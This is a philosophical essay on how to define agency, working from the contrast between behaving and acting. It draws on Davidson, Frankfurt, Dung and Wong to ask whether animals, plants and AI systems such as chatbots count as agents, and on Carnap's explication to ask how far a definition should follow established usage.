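# Established Usage and the Definition of Agency: Behaving versus Being an Agent

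## What agents, actions and behaviour are

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is that ability or its exercise. Adult humans are agents if anything is. People disagree about whether infants, dogs, bacteria, companies and, more recently, computer programs are agents, and most of these disagreements stem from different views of what it takes to act.

Some cases make the trouble easier to see. A doctor taps a patient below the kneecap with a small hammer, and the lower leg swings up. That afternoon the patient kicks a ball in the park. The leg may move in much the same way both times, but the patient kicked the ball and did not, in the same sense, jerk the knee. A cat flattens itself in the grass and creeps towards a bird. The scarlet gilia, a wild flower, changes from darker to lighter shades over its season. Paige and Whitham, in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by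 scarlet gilia*, found that the change coincides with the departure of the hummingbirds, that the remaining hawkmoths prefer lighter flowers, and that plants that change colour reproduce more successfully than those that don't. Somebody types a question to a chatbot, a program that runs on a language model (an AI system that learns to predict text), and reads a fluent answer.

All of this is behaviour in the broad sense of what a system as a whole does or undergoes in response to internal or external conditions, with or without a purpose. Biologists have not settled on a narrower sense. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, defined it in 1955 as "the total movements made by the intact animal". That excludes the flower, which is not an animal, and does not clearly cover a cat lying still in ambush. Levitis and colleagues (2009) complain that many published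 definitions are too vague to apply, and that others are so specific to one group of organisms that they exclude all others. In everyday English, as *The Things We Do* points out, people commonly speak of the behaviour of nonliving things too. Where to draw the line depends partly on what the definition is for. Calvo Garzón and a colleague (2011), who treat plants as behaving organisms, call themselves "lumpers" and grant that stressing the differences between groups of species is just as valid. The broad sense is useful for discussing agency because calling something behaviour then leaves open whether there is an agent behind it.

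An action is something an agent does, such as a kick, as opposed to something that merely happens to it or in it, such as a knee jerk. Whenever I raise my arm, it also goes up, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of my raising it once we take away its going up. As a contrast case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a sleeper whose arm goes up because someone is tickling them. The verb "do" doesn't distinguish the two cases. People who cough, sneeze, blink or thrash about in seizures have in some minimal sense "done" these things, although they are usually altogether passive throughout, according to an older entry on action in the same encyclopedia.

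"Acting on" something is no better as a guide. Fire acts on the log it burns, and chemists speak of bleaching agents. In that sense, everything that causes a change has agency. Philosophers nearly always mean something narrower, which includes the cat stalking the bird but not the fire. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle also distinguishes what cats do from what people do when they make a phone call or knit a sweater. The flower and the chatbot have no agreed place on this scale. In *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, Luca Ferrero explains why the book has no chapter called "What is agency?". He thinks the core instances are intuitively clear enough, but doubts that anyone could state uncontroversially what the concept stands for.

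### Moral agency and consciousness

People confuse agency with moral agency and moral status. Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons. A cat that kills a bird has done nothing wrong, since it cannot treat the bird's suffering as a reason to stop, but stalking the bird was still an action. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung asks which AI systems are agents. He sets moral agency aside on the ground that it is one specific form of agency and that agency in general does not require it. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but is not a moral agent.

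Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the felt quality of pain. Dung defines agency without reference to consciousness for two reasons. First, consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, so if judgments about agency depended on judgments about consciousness, they would be just as contestable. Second, a concept of agency that does not depend on consciousness can identify differences between animals and AI systems that debates about consciousness do not already cover. These are good reasons to keep the concepts separate, but they are not evidence that something without experience could have every form of agency. Dung treats whether it could as an open empirical question.

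The separation is useful for chatbots. Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of consciousness in AI agents that run on language models, given that what they do can be regarded as "merely" role play. Someone might answer no and still hold that such a system acts, in some thinner sense, when it uses software tools to carry out a task.

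### The standard conception and the standard theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose key works appeared in 1957 and 1963. It consists of two claims. The first is that intentional action is basic and all other action derives from it. The second is that acting intentionally and acting for a reason are closely related; Anscombe and the early Davidson held that they are the same.

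An unintentional action can derive from an intentional one. If you come home and turn on the light, you may alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You meant to turn on the light and did not mean to alert anybody, but alerting him is still something you did. For Anscombe and Davidson, this is a single event with two descriptions, and an event is an action as long as it is intentional under at least one of its descriptions. Alvin Goldman preferred to count two actions, the first of which generates the second. On either account, an unintentional action requires an intentional one. A knee jerk is not an action, because the patient did not mean to do it under any description. It follows that a being is an agent just in case it can act intentionally.

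The standard theory adds an account of what makes an action intentional. Roughly, the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the action in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Davidson's argument for the causal requirement has held up well. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Either desire, paired with its belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that only the first pair caused him to go. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another explanation of what makes it true that Larry acted on one pair and not the other.

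Later versions of the theory place an intention between the desire and the movement. Michael Bratman argued that someone who wants clean teeth and believes that dentists clean them will not go to the dentist until they settle on going. The theory includes the proviso "in the right way" because of cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, and defenders of the theory have found it very hard to say what was wrong with the way the desire caused it.

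Some philosophers accept the standard conception, that action derives from intentional action, but reject the standard theory. They hold that citing a person's goal explains what she did without naming a cause of it. Most philosophers, though, accept the causal account. On that account, the kick in the opening cases is an action, while the knee jerk and the flower's change of colour are mere behaviour. The cat and the chatbot are agents if they have beliefs, desires or intentions that cause what they do in the right way, so the dispute about whether they are agents becomes a dispute about their minds.

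### Minimal agency

Davidson thought that cats have no beliefs, because a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and he assumed that animals lack that concept. Since he also explained all action through intentional action, he seems committed to the conclusion that a cat never acts. Few philosophers now accept this conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes scepticism about animal agency as "moribund".

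Many critics of the standard conception conclude that it captures one kind of agency, perhaps the central kind, and that there is a more basic kind. They therefore look for minimal agency, the least a system must have to count as an agent. One reason is that in ordinary speech people say a squirrel is digging because it thinks there are nuts there, and they take themselves to be stating a fact. Another is that people do a great deal out of habit, without deliberating or thinking about their own thoughts, so a test that excludes cats because they don't deliberate would also exclude much of what people do. A third is that reasoning adults grow out of infants, and humans evolved from animals that did not reason. If only full rational agency counts as agency, it is hard to see what rational agency could have developed from.

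Accounts of agency differ on how low to set the minimum. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes a form of action that infants, dogs and rats can all manage, which is fitting what they do to a purpose in whatever way they can. The knee jerk does not qualify, because the paper classes reflexes as "response behaviours", which can be explained by associations between stimulus and response without mentioning the agent's purpose. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues set a much lower minimum in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, they define an agent as a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. By "doing something" they mean adaptively regulating its exchanges with its surroundings, and they also require that the entity sustain itself through its own metabolism. A bacterium does all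 this without representing any goal to itself. Existing machines do not meet these conditions, so on this definition they are not even minimal agents.

Dung sets a different minimum. He calls a system minimally goal-directed if there are states that it aims for in many different kinds of situation and tries to maintain when something disturbs them, and he holds that a system without such states is not an agent. All living things meet this minimum, including the scarlet gilia, and so does a chess program. A table does not, because it does not move. A pocket calculator does not either, because there is no state that it continually seeks out or maintains, so describing it as wanting to get its sums right does not help anyone understand it. Bacteria are therefore agents by both Dung's minimum and Barandiaran's, but a chess program is an agent only by Dung's, because Barandiaran's requires a metabolism.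 Whether machines can have "even minimal" agency thus depends, to an uncomfortable extent, on whose minimum one picks.

All of these proposals involve the pursuit of goals, which is an old idea. William James, in a passage at the start of *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of a mind. He denied that sticks and stones have minds because they seem to move only when something pushes them. People also judge agency by degree. A honeybee that repeatedly bounces off a window pane seems less of an agent at that moment than one that finds its way round. According to *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013), people tend to attribute less agency to a creature whose behaviour is obviously automatic, repetitive or arbitrary, and more to one that adapts to changing conditions.

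Dung interprets talk of what a chess program "aims for" through Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, rather than as a figure of speech. Taking this stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and as acting rationally on them. A player can sometimes anticipate a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to capture her queen, without knowing anything about its code. For Dennett, such ascriptions are appropriate if they reliably yield successful predictions, and no deeper inner state has to back them up. Goals are still not a matter of taste, because, as Dung reads him, the patterns in the behaviour are objectively there and the stance is the way to discern them. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists about mental states, who think a belief should be ascribed only to something that has the appropriate internal state with the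 appropriate content. Dennett's view poses no obvious obstacle to agency in machines, whereas a realist first has to examine the machine's internal states, and may not know what to look for.

### What a definition of agency has to settle

Explananda are the things that a theory or concept is meant to explain, such as the rise and fall of the sea for a theory of the tides. Dung counts the difference between merely behaving and being an agent among the original explananda of the notion of agency.

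Anyone defining agency therefore has to decide how closely to follow the way people already use the notion. Dung asks that a definition stay faithful to established usage unless departing from it brings enough benefit. They also have to decide whose usage to follow, since a pet owner, a philosopher in Davidson's tradition and a biologist who studies bacteria would classify the opening cases differently. The definition also has to explain something, and it seems this should include at least what the kick has that the knee jerk lacks.

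The choice of definition matters in practice because claims about AI systems often depend on whether the systems are agents. The dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but several philosophers have recently argued or suggested that some form of agency would be enough without it. People who fear that advanced AI could seize power are usually thinking of systems that pursue their own goals. Dung calls the link between agency and such risks controversial, but argues that a system without goals will not systematically seek power, though people could still use it to do harm. In both debates, calling a system an agent can imply very little or a great deal, depending on the definition. If even a bacterium has agency, then a chess program's agency is not in itself a reason to worry about the program's rights or plans. But if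 agency requires reflecting on one's reasons, a program could do enormous damage in pursuit of a goal without being an agent.

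## Why the difference between behaving and being an agent needs explaining

The kick and the knee jerk came from the same patient, so comparing them raises the question of which of a person's movements are actions. Comparing the cat with the scarlet gilia instead raises the question of which behaving things are agents. Philosophers often conflate these two contrasts, which can be called the contrast within a life and the contrast between systems. They should be distinguished because a theory can explain one without explaining the other.

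### The contrast within a life

In 1971 Davidson asked what distinguishes the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him, and used one of his mornings as an example. The sound of a violin woke him. He dozed, got up, shaved and went downstairs, stumbled on the edge of a rug, and spilled his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Getting up and shaving were things he did, stumbling was something that happened to him, and dozing is hard to classify. People easily agree on most of these cases without a theory, which gave Davidson some hope that there might be a principle behind their agreement. Stating that principle might explain why the hard cases are hard. He also allowed that the question might be misguided.

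"He spilled the coffee" is true whether he meant to spill it, emptied the cup on purpose thinking it held tea, or had his hand jiggled by somebody. Only in the last case is the spilling not an action. Davidson treats the mistake about the tea like the case of the burglar. The man emptied the cup intentionally, so spilling the coffee was an action too. Grammar doesn't distinguish actions from other events, since "I danced" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form.

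Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm is a narrower version of Davidson's. *Actions* (1975) first asks what distinguishes people's actions from other events, sets that question aside as too big, and makes a "customary substitution" by asking what distinguishes a person's raising his arm from his arm's rising. This substitution helps because the movement is the same in both cases, so whatever differs must be what makes one of them an action. But the arm also belongs to a person in both cases, so even a perfect answer may take for granted everything that makes a person the sort of thing that can raise an arm.

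Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), described the task as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. Most philosophers favoured causal theories, such as Davidson's, which locate the difference in what led up to the movement. Frankfurt thought this implausible, because it means that nothing happening while a person's arm rises makes it true that he is raising it. He proposed instead that people act when they guide their movements as the movements happen.

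Guidance doesn't have to involve effort. Luca Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), points out that someone who lets the wind fill her sails is still exercising agency if she monitors the boat's course and is ready to correct it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) says that later philosophers have used Frankfurt's idea to account for passive, automatic and habitual actions without treating mental states as causes, but argues that the versions proposed so far are problematic.

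### Frankfurt's spider

Frankfurt compares a spider walking across a table with a spider whose legs a boy moves in much the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. The legs move in both cases, but the spider is walking only in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the unaided walk as a low-level kind of active doing, in which the spider directly controls its legs and their movements have a purpose for the spider.

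The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quote Frankfurt's conclusion from this that the contrast in the spider's case and the contrast in ours "are the same", because each separates purposive behaviour that belongs to the creature as an agent from movement that does not. Spiders lack the "distinctive higher faculties" that come into play when people act, so those faculties can't explain the contrast, even in people, and neither can any concept that doesn't apply to spiders. If Frankfurt is right, a theory that explains raising an arm by the person's ability to weigh reasons relies on the wrong feature.

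One way to defend Davidson's theory is to ask whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions, as *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* does. If spiders do have intentions, a spider's walk across the table can be an action by the theory's own test. Davidson himself could not have made this reply, since he denied that even cats have beliefs, but his followers can.

The other way is to deny that the two contrasts are the same. Ferrero describes a dispute about how the kinds of agency are related. On the additive view, richer kinds add powers to simpler ones without changing how those work. On the other view, a capacity such as reasoning transforms everything else the creature does. Frankfurt's argument depends on something like the additive view. If reasoning transforms action, then "purposive behaviour that belongs to the creature" may be true of both the spider's walk and a person's, but for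 different reasons. The spider therefore doesn't refute the standard theory, but it does make it hard to assume without further argument that an account of human action covers every other agent.

### The contrast between systems

Frankfurt took it for granted that spiders are agents. People would first want to settle whether an infant, a vine or a robot is an agent, and so the second contrast grew out of the first. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong treats the two contrasts as separate problems. The "problem of action" is to determine when a stretch of a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency, and the "problem of agenthood" is to determine whether the system can act at all. Wong argues that philosophers worked almost entirely on the problem of action because they had healthy adult humans in mind, and hardly anyone doubts that those are agents. He names Nietzsche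 as an occasional exception.

The problem of agenthood comes first in one sense, because anyone who asks which of a robot's movements are its actions already assumes that it has some. But as Wong notes, deciding whether the robot is an agent also takes some idea of what its actions would be. In practice, people have to go back and forth between the two questions.

Ferrero distinguishes belonging to the kind "agent" from playing the role of an agent on some occasion. If someone grabs your arm and moves it, you still belong to that kind, but you are not the agent of that movement. A person who is temporarily unconscious also remains an agent in kind, because she still has a capacity for action, though she isn't using it. Knowing that a being is an agent therefore doesn't settle whether any particular sneeze or stumble was an action.

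Being able to sort a system's movements into active and passive also does not show that the system is an agent, though this mistake is more tempting. Wong imagines an artificial system that produces one output through learning and another because of a glitch in its circuit. Anyone can tell the two apart, and may want to say that the system was active in producing the first and passive in producing the second. Wong warns that being able to draw this distinction does not show that the system is active in any substantial way. The same is true of simpler devices. A thermostat may switch on the heating because the room has cooled or because somebody has knocked against it. A clockwork toy spider walks by itself until a boy ties strings to its legs. Both devices have a normal way of working that can be interfered with, but few people would call either an agent. Frankfurt's spider must have something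 that the toy lacks, and comparing the spider's own movements with those produced by strings does not show what it is.

The two judgments also rest on different evidence. An action and a mere movement can look identical, so an observer may be unable to classify a single twitch. Wong remarks that people seem more confident when judging whether the whole system is an agent. Someone who watches a mouse for an hour may be sure that it is an agent but unsure whether many of its movements were actions.

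### The argument from the original explanandum

The reasoning behind Dung's claim about the original explananda of agency runs as follows:

1. Philosophers introduced the notion of agency to mark the contrast between merely behaving and acting, or being an agent.
2. A definition that cannot draw this contrast leaves that work undone.
3. A definition that leaves undone the work for which people introduced a notion has missed its subject.
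4. So a definition of agency that cannot draw the contrast has missed its subject.

Ferrero's introduction of agency shows why someone would accept this. He starts with the contrast between the motions of galaxies and a hummingbird drinking from a flower, or between a nosebleed and a conversation with friends, and introduces the word "agency" only afterwards. He thinks every quick definition of it is either uninformative or too broad, and he is willing to use one only as a temporary "stand-in" for whatever capacity explains the contrast.

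Similarly, doctors have often named a disease by its symptoms before they knew the cause, and used the name for whatever produces those symptoms. If a researcher later offers a theory of that disease that implies patients would have no symptoms, her theory is about something else.

A definition of agency has to identify a feature that a kick has and a knee jerk lacks. A list with kicks on one side and knee jerks on the other would draw the contrast without explaining it, just as a list of patients is not a diagnosis. The feature also has to make sense of why people treat the two so differently. Ferrero observes, for example, that it would be a mistake to dodge a dog that is chasing you as if it were a flying ball. If a person chases you, you can also demand to know why, and hold him to account if he has no good answer.

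### Which contrast, and who introduced the notion

The opening premise is a vague historical claim. Davidson and Frankfurt wanted to distinguish a person's actions from that person's other movements, whereas Dung wants to know which systems are agents. Someone could accept that the notion began as a way of marking off a person's actions and deny that it was ever meant to distinguish agents from other systems. The reply is that philosophers have since come to want the notion for this purpose too. Ferrero, for one, introduces it with examples from the world at large as well as from a single life. That seems right to me about present-day philosophy, but it makes the contrast between systems "original" only in a loose sense.

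Other writers define agency for other purposes. Wong quotes Russell and Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence, which defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. Each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. A thermostat appears to meet this definition. Engineers can use the definition to describe very different programs in one framework, whether or not it separates acting from merely behaving. The argument therefore doesn't count against the definition, unless a reader infers from the word "agent" that a program has purposes of its own.

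The third premise is too strong. "Atom" comes from a Greek word meaning "uncuttable", yet physicists now split atoms and are still talking about the same things. They could drop indivisibility because atoms still explained much else, such as why substances combine in fixed proportions. A definition of agency might likewise be justified in dropping the contrast between behaving and being an agent if it explained enough other things. The premise should therefore say that a definition that doesn't do the concept's original job has missed its subject unless what it does explain makes up for the loss. Anyone who wants to give up the contrast would still have to show that their definition meets this condition.

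### Whether behaviour is clear enough to contrast with anything

A contrast between agency and behaviour is hard to draw without knowing what behaviour is. Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009), in *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, searched textbooks, dictionaries and papers for definitions. They found more than 25 that differ in what they count as behaviour, and over 100 sources that they thought should have defined it but did not. Uher, in *What is behaviour*, also notes that many standard works leave behaviour undefined even though it is their central subject, and that researchers often seem to rely on intuition.

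Levitis and colleagues then wrote 13 general statements, such as "Behavior always involves movement", and 20 examples to test them. They tried an early version on students, then put the questions online for members of three scientific societies, who could answer that they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. The analysis covers 174 people: 97 from the Animal Behavior Society, 63 from the International Society for Applied Ethology and 14 from the Society for Plant Neurobiology. Of these, 124 described themselves as professionals in behavioural biology.

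The table gives approval ratings for some of the examples, with each "unsure" counting as half a yes.

| Example | Approval as behaviour |
|---|---|
| Geese fly in a V formation | 99% |
| A spider builds a web | 97% |
| A person decides to do nothing tomorrow if it rains | 80% |
| A dog salivates in anticipation of feeding time | 75% |
| A chameleon changes colour in response to sunlight | 57% |
| A plant bends its leaves towards a light source | 48% |
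| A person's heart beats harder after a nightmare | 34% |
| A strong current sweeps a beetle away | 5% |

None of the 33 questions produced a unanimous answer, and 52% of the respondents contradicted themselves. The professionals did so about as often as everyone else. Of the 24 people who agreed that behaviour always works through muscles, 18 also accepted that a sponge, which has no muscles, is behaving when it pumps water to gather food.

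The exact percentages warrant some caution, because respondents chose themselves after invitations went out through society directors and newsletter editors, and because the rate of contradiction depends on which pairs of answers count as contradictory. If Levitis and colleagues had included the more debatable pairs, the rate would have been close to 90%. But any reasonable count supports the main finding that people who study behaviour for a living do not share a definition of it.

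Their own proposal creates a further difficulty, because a more demanding notion of behaviour leaves less for a definition of agency to explain. They define behaviour as the internally coordinated responses of whole living organisms, whether individuals or groups, to internal or external stimuli, and they exclude responses that are easier to understand as development. A chatbot is not a living organism, so on this definition it does not behave, and the question whether it merely behaves cannot arise. The definition also excludes sweating, on the ground that processes in tissues and organs are enough to explain it. What remains looks a good deal like minimal agency. Wong quotes the philosopher Tyler Burge, who requires of primitive agents only that the whole organism produce coordinated, functioning behaviour from its central capacities. A seminar abstract from the University of Oslo describes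 the biologists' narrow sense of behaviour as "self-caused movement" attributable to "the organism acting as a whole", which makes acting part of the definition of behaviour.

Using "behaviour" in the broad sense avoids this problem. Its outer limit is unclear, but this does little harm, because a contrast can be useful without precise boundaries. *Plant Studies May Lead Us to Rethink the Concept of Behavior* points out that biology flourishes although one author counted over 60 definitions of life in its literature. The test cases for agency also don't have to be disputed cases of behaviour. Most of the biologists accepted that a salivating dog is behaving, and presumably few would deny that a dog running after a ball is behaving too. A definition of agency that didn't distinguish salivating from running after a ball would be inadequate wherever the limits of behaviour lie.

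### One contrast, a matter of degree, or several

Sneezing, compulsive hand-washing and children's laughter at a clown fall between things we do and things that happen to us. Ferrero adds the case of someone under another person's spell or authority, whose agency is severely constrained but not entirely bypassed. Perhaps reflexes and deliberate acts differ only by degree, and there is no difference between behaving and acting for a definition to explain.

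This doesn't follow. The difference between hot and cold is a matter of degree, but physicists still explained it by discovering what hot things have more of. A graded definition of agency can meet the constraint in the same way, as long as it specifies what increases with agency and ranks the kick well above the knee jerk.

The argument would face a more serious problem if "agency" covered several unrelated contrasts. Agency could turn out to be like dropsy, a swelling caused by excess fluid, which doctors treated as a disease until it became clear that failing hearts, kidneys and livers can all produce it. Ferrero describes four pictures of agency that guide philosophers' work, often without their noticing, and each contrasts agency with something different. In the first, an agent creates something new, and the threat is captivity. In the second, the model is an organism that keeps itself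 alive, and the threat is death. The third contrasts movements that fit and flow from an agent's psychology with movements that do not. In the fourth, agency is making up one's mind in response to reasons, rather than being moved by mere causes. Picking at random between two equally good paths is a model case of agency in the first picture but a marginal one in the fourth. Ferrero thinks it is too early to say whether anyone can reconcile the four.

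If nobody can, there is no single original explanandum, and step 1 of the argument is false as it stands. We could still make a weaker demand, that anyone who defines agency specify which contrast the definition draws and explain that contrast. Two definitions could then classify the chess program differently without contradicting each other, because they would be explaining different contrasts.

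### The behaviourist objection

Behaviourists, who dominated much of psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, wanted to explain what animals and people do through stimuli and past learning, without appealing to inner purposes. On the most radical version of this view, the distinction between acting and merely behaving is just a holdover from everyday talk. If a psychologist can predict both a knee jerk and a kick from the circumstances and the patient's history, calling one of them an action adds nothing to the science.

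The behaviourists were less radical in practice. B. F. Skinner separated reflexes, which a stimulus elicits, from what he called operant behaviour, which an animal emits and whose consequences make it more or less likely to recur. His distinction was close to the old one, although he explained it without mentioning purposes. Physiologists similarly contrast rigid reflexes with flexible, goal-directed behaviour of the whole organism, which, Wong reports, they attribute to control by the central nervous system.

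Davidson gave a different reply to the objection. EBSCO's *Essays on Actions and Events by Donald Davidson* presents his work as a challenge to the behaviourism of the time because it holds that beliefs and intentions help to cause actions. If they do, a science that ignores them leaves out some of the causes. Larry's trip to the barber looks the same whether he went for the haircut or the cream soda, but what he would have done if the barber had been ill depends on his reason for going.

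A determined behaviourist could insist that nothing in nature corresponds to the contrast between acting and merely behaving. He would then be denying that there are agents in the philosopher's sense, much as an atheist denies that there are gods. This isn't a counterexample to the argument, because it doesn't offer a rival definition of what an agent is.

### Starting from human action

A theory that perfectly explains the contrast within a human life may still be a poor guide to the contrast between systems. In the summary of *Agency* (2026), Elisabeth Pacherie observes that philosophers trying to explain activity and passivity have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to give positive accounts of more elementary forms of agency.

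Suppose that acting means carrying out an intention that one has formed for reasons. A theorist who starts from this definition can credit a spider with intentions and reasons, which may be more mind than it has, or describe its walk as action without deliberation, plans or language. But a falling stone also lacks deliberation, plans and language, so the second description does not distinguish the spider from the stone. A positive account would have to identify something that the spider has and that the stone and the clockwork toy do not. Pacherie proposes turning to simpler forms of behaviour and asking what minimal conditions they must meet to count as genuine agency.

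Modelling agency on living things also has problems. Ferrero worries that this approach fits simple organisms well but is much less plausible for people who reflect on their reasons. It may also rule out robots because they have no metabolism, without considering what they do. So a definition that draws one of the contrasts convincingly may distort the other, and anyone proposing a definition should test it on both.

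### The active–passive contrast in machines

Wong finds two camps in discussions of artificial agency and complains that neither adequately defends its position. Sceptics dismiss talk of AI systems doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains or that scarecrows scare off birds. Believers assume from the outset that such systems act, and he places the AI textbook in this camp. He finds it odd that AI researchers attribute agency to machines so readily when many of them are cautious about whether machines understand anything, since the two issues are not very different.

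Wong distinguishes two ways of investigating the question. An "architectural" approach, which resembles physiology, starts with clear cases of agents, asks what inner organisation enables them to act, and looks for something similar elsewhere. Theories that require a faculty of reason and theories that require a self-maintaining, lifelike organisation both use this method, though they disagree about nearly everything else. A "behavioural" approach resembles fieldwork on an unknown species, where the observer can only watch and interact with the creature to see whether it behaves as if it were acting. Investigators who use the first approach typically go wrong by dismissing agents with an unfamiliar architecture, and those who use only the second by finding agency where there is none. Wong concludes that an investigation has to draw on both. He thinks that if researchers discovered that a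 system had no plausible inner basis for agency, they would stop calling it an agent, even if its behaviour had met strict criteria.

Wong's test case is ChatGPT, which converses fluently. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that its outputs earn more reward. Wong allows that this would appear to give the system goals of its own "in some sense", but he attributes researchers' doubts to two facts. Nobody understood well how the training produced the abilities, and the system did poorly on tests of abstract reasoning such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. He argues that broad abilities in humans and higher animals rest on narrower ones, so a system that talks well but fails at basic abstraction gives grounds for suspicion.

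Wong was writing in 2024, and language models have since become much better at the puzzles. Their performance on these puzzles is therefore no longer a reason to doubt that language models are agents. Better scores don't settle whether they are agents, though, because a system could give the same answer whether it solved the puzzle as an agent or merely produced an output.

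## Why a definition should stay close to established usage

A definition could explain the difference between behaving and acting and still put the boundary somewhere surprising, for example by excluding infants or including thermostats. Dung holds that an account of agency should be faithful to how science, philosophy and everyday talk already use the notion, and that "proportional theoretical advantages" should justify any deviation from typical usage.

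His reason is that a very revisionary account might leave out what is distinctive about agency and no longer explain the contrast between merely behaving and being an agent. The word "typical" also matters, because a definition can leave out some well-established uses, such as chemists' talk of bleaching agents, without losing anything that interests people who are curious about agency.

### One virtue among six

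Faithfulness is one of six virtues that Dung thinks an account of agency should have.

| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Origin-neutrality | The account allows that agents can come about in different ways, such as evolution or design |
| Multiple realizability | It allows that different materials, such as brain tissue or silicon, can support agency |
| Distinctive epistemic role | Agency explains something that sentience, cognition and rationality don't already explain |
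| Faithfulness | The account fits established usage, or gains enough by departing from it |
| Determinacy | For most kinds of beings there is a fact about whether they are agents, and ideally a way to test it |
| Informativeness | The account can describe in detail how agency differs between humans, animals and AI systems |

He introduces these as desirable qualities, so an account that falls short on one of them could still be the best available. He also allows an account to depart from established usage if it does better on the other qualities or is more helpful in ethical debates about AI.

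Giving established usage a veto would be hard to combine with the rest of the list. People disagree about whether bacteria are agents, so a definition that copied usage perfectly would leave that question open, and too many such gaps would make the definition indeterminate. Origin-neutrality can also conflict with usage, since some researchers, such as Barandiaran and his colleagues, require an agent to have a metabolism. Dung instead assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, arguing that an account that excludes them can't be used to describe how AI systems differ from one another. He allows that investigation might show that only living things can be agents, but thinks this would be an empirical discovery. Someone who takes metabolism to be part of what "agent" means will reply that the meaning of the word already settles the question.

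Dung argues that his account is faithful because earlier researchers had already connected each of its five dimensions with agency. That is weaker evidence than he suggests. People associate wings, egg-laying and singing with birds, but a definition that required only one of these features would count mosquitoes, platypuses and human singers as birds. Dung's account is much stricter, since it makes the pursuit of goals necessary for agency. But to judge whether a definition is faithful, we have to check how it classifies things as well as where its parts came from.

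### Usage as evidence and usage as a cost

Dung leaves open whether defining agency is a metaphysical or a pragmatic project. On the metaphysical reading, agency has a nature of its own, which an account should capture. The six virtues are then evidence that an account is true, because its truth would explain why it is useful. On the pragmatic reading, the aim is a notion of agency that helps people compare humans, animals and machines and think about how to treat them, whether or not it matches any independent facts. He notes that this second project can count as conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and redesign of concepts.

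The reason to respect usage depends on the reading. If agency has a nature, people's classifications probably track something real, because people have long had to tell agents, such as predators and neighbours, from other things. Anyone who rejects those classifications should be able to explain how people went wrong, as a zoologist can explain that sailors took whales for fish because whales are fish-shaped and live in the sea.

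On the pragmatic reading, a definition should stay close to established usage because switching to a new one is disruptive. Researchers have published findings about "agents" and lawyers have drafted rules about them, and a new definition may leave it unclear which of these still apply. The new definition therefore has to be enough better than the old one to justify the disruption.

The pragmatic and metaphysical readings also differ on what counts as an advantage. Suppose a regulator saves time by defining an AI agent as any program that runs for over an hour without a human prompt. On the pragmatic reading, the time saved counts slightly in the definition's favour. On the metaphysical reading, it doesn't count at all, since the definition saves time only because running time is easy to measure. A definition's usefulness is evidence that it is true when its truth best explains why it is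 useful, but Dung offers no general test for when this is the case.

### Carnap's theory of explication

The best-known theory of how to replace an inexact concept with a more exact one comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set it out most fully in 1950. He called the process explication, the inexact concept the explicandum, and the more exact one the explicatum.

Before replacing anything, the theorist has to clarify which use of the old concept is at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the example of Alfred Tarski, who explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence" but not as it occurs in "true friend". The theorist then states rules for using the new concept. Carnap had four requirements for it:

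1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
2. Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people formulate many general statements, such as scientific laws.
4. Simplicity: among candidates that do well enough otherwise, the simplest is best.

Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that each requirement is a matter of degree, and that an explicatum is adequate if it meets them all to a sufficient degree.

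Carnap's example was the concept of a fish. The everyday concept once covered whales, and it served fishmongers well. Biologists replaced it with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, meaning roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. The new concept excluded whales but still covered most of what people had called fish. Biologists accepted the change because the new concept was more useful in their research.

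The whale was clearly a fish by the old standard, so biologists reversed a settled judgment when they reclassified it. Using a new concept to settle a case that the old one left open is much easier to justify, because there is no agreed answer to give up. Calling bacteria agents mostly settles an open case, whereas denying that cats are agents reverses a judgment that most people would make without hesitating.

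In 2006, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that settled an open question but also changed established usage. They had discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, and had no accepted definition for deciding whether it was the tenth planet. The new definition excluded Eris, along with Pluto, which had already been classed as a planet. The other eight planets kept their status. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes this as a widely accepted and largely unproblematic case.

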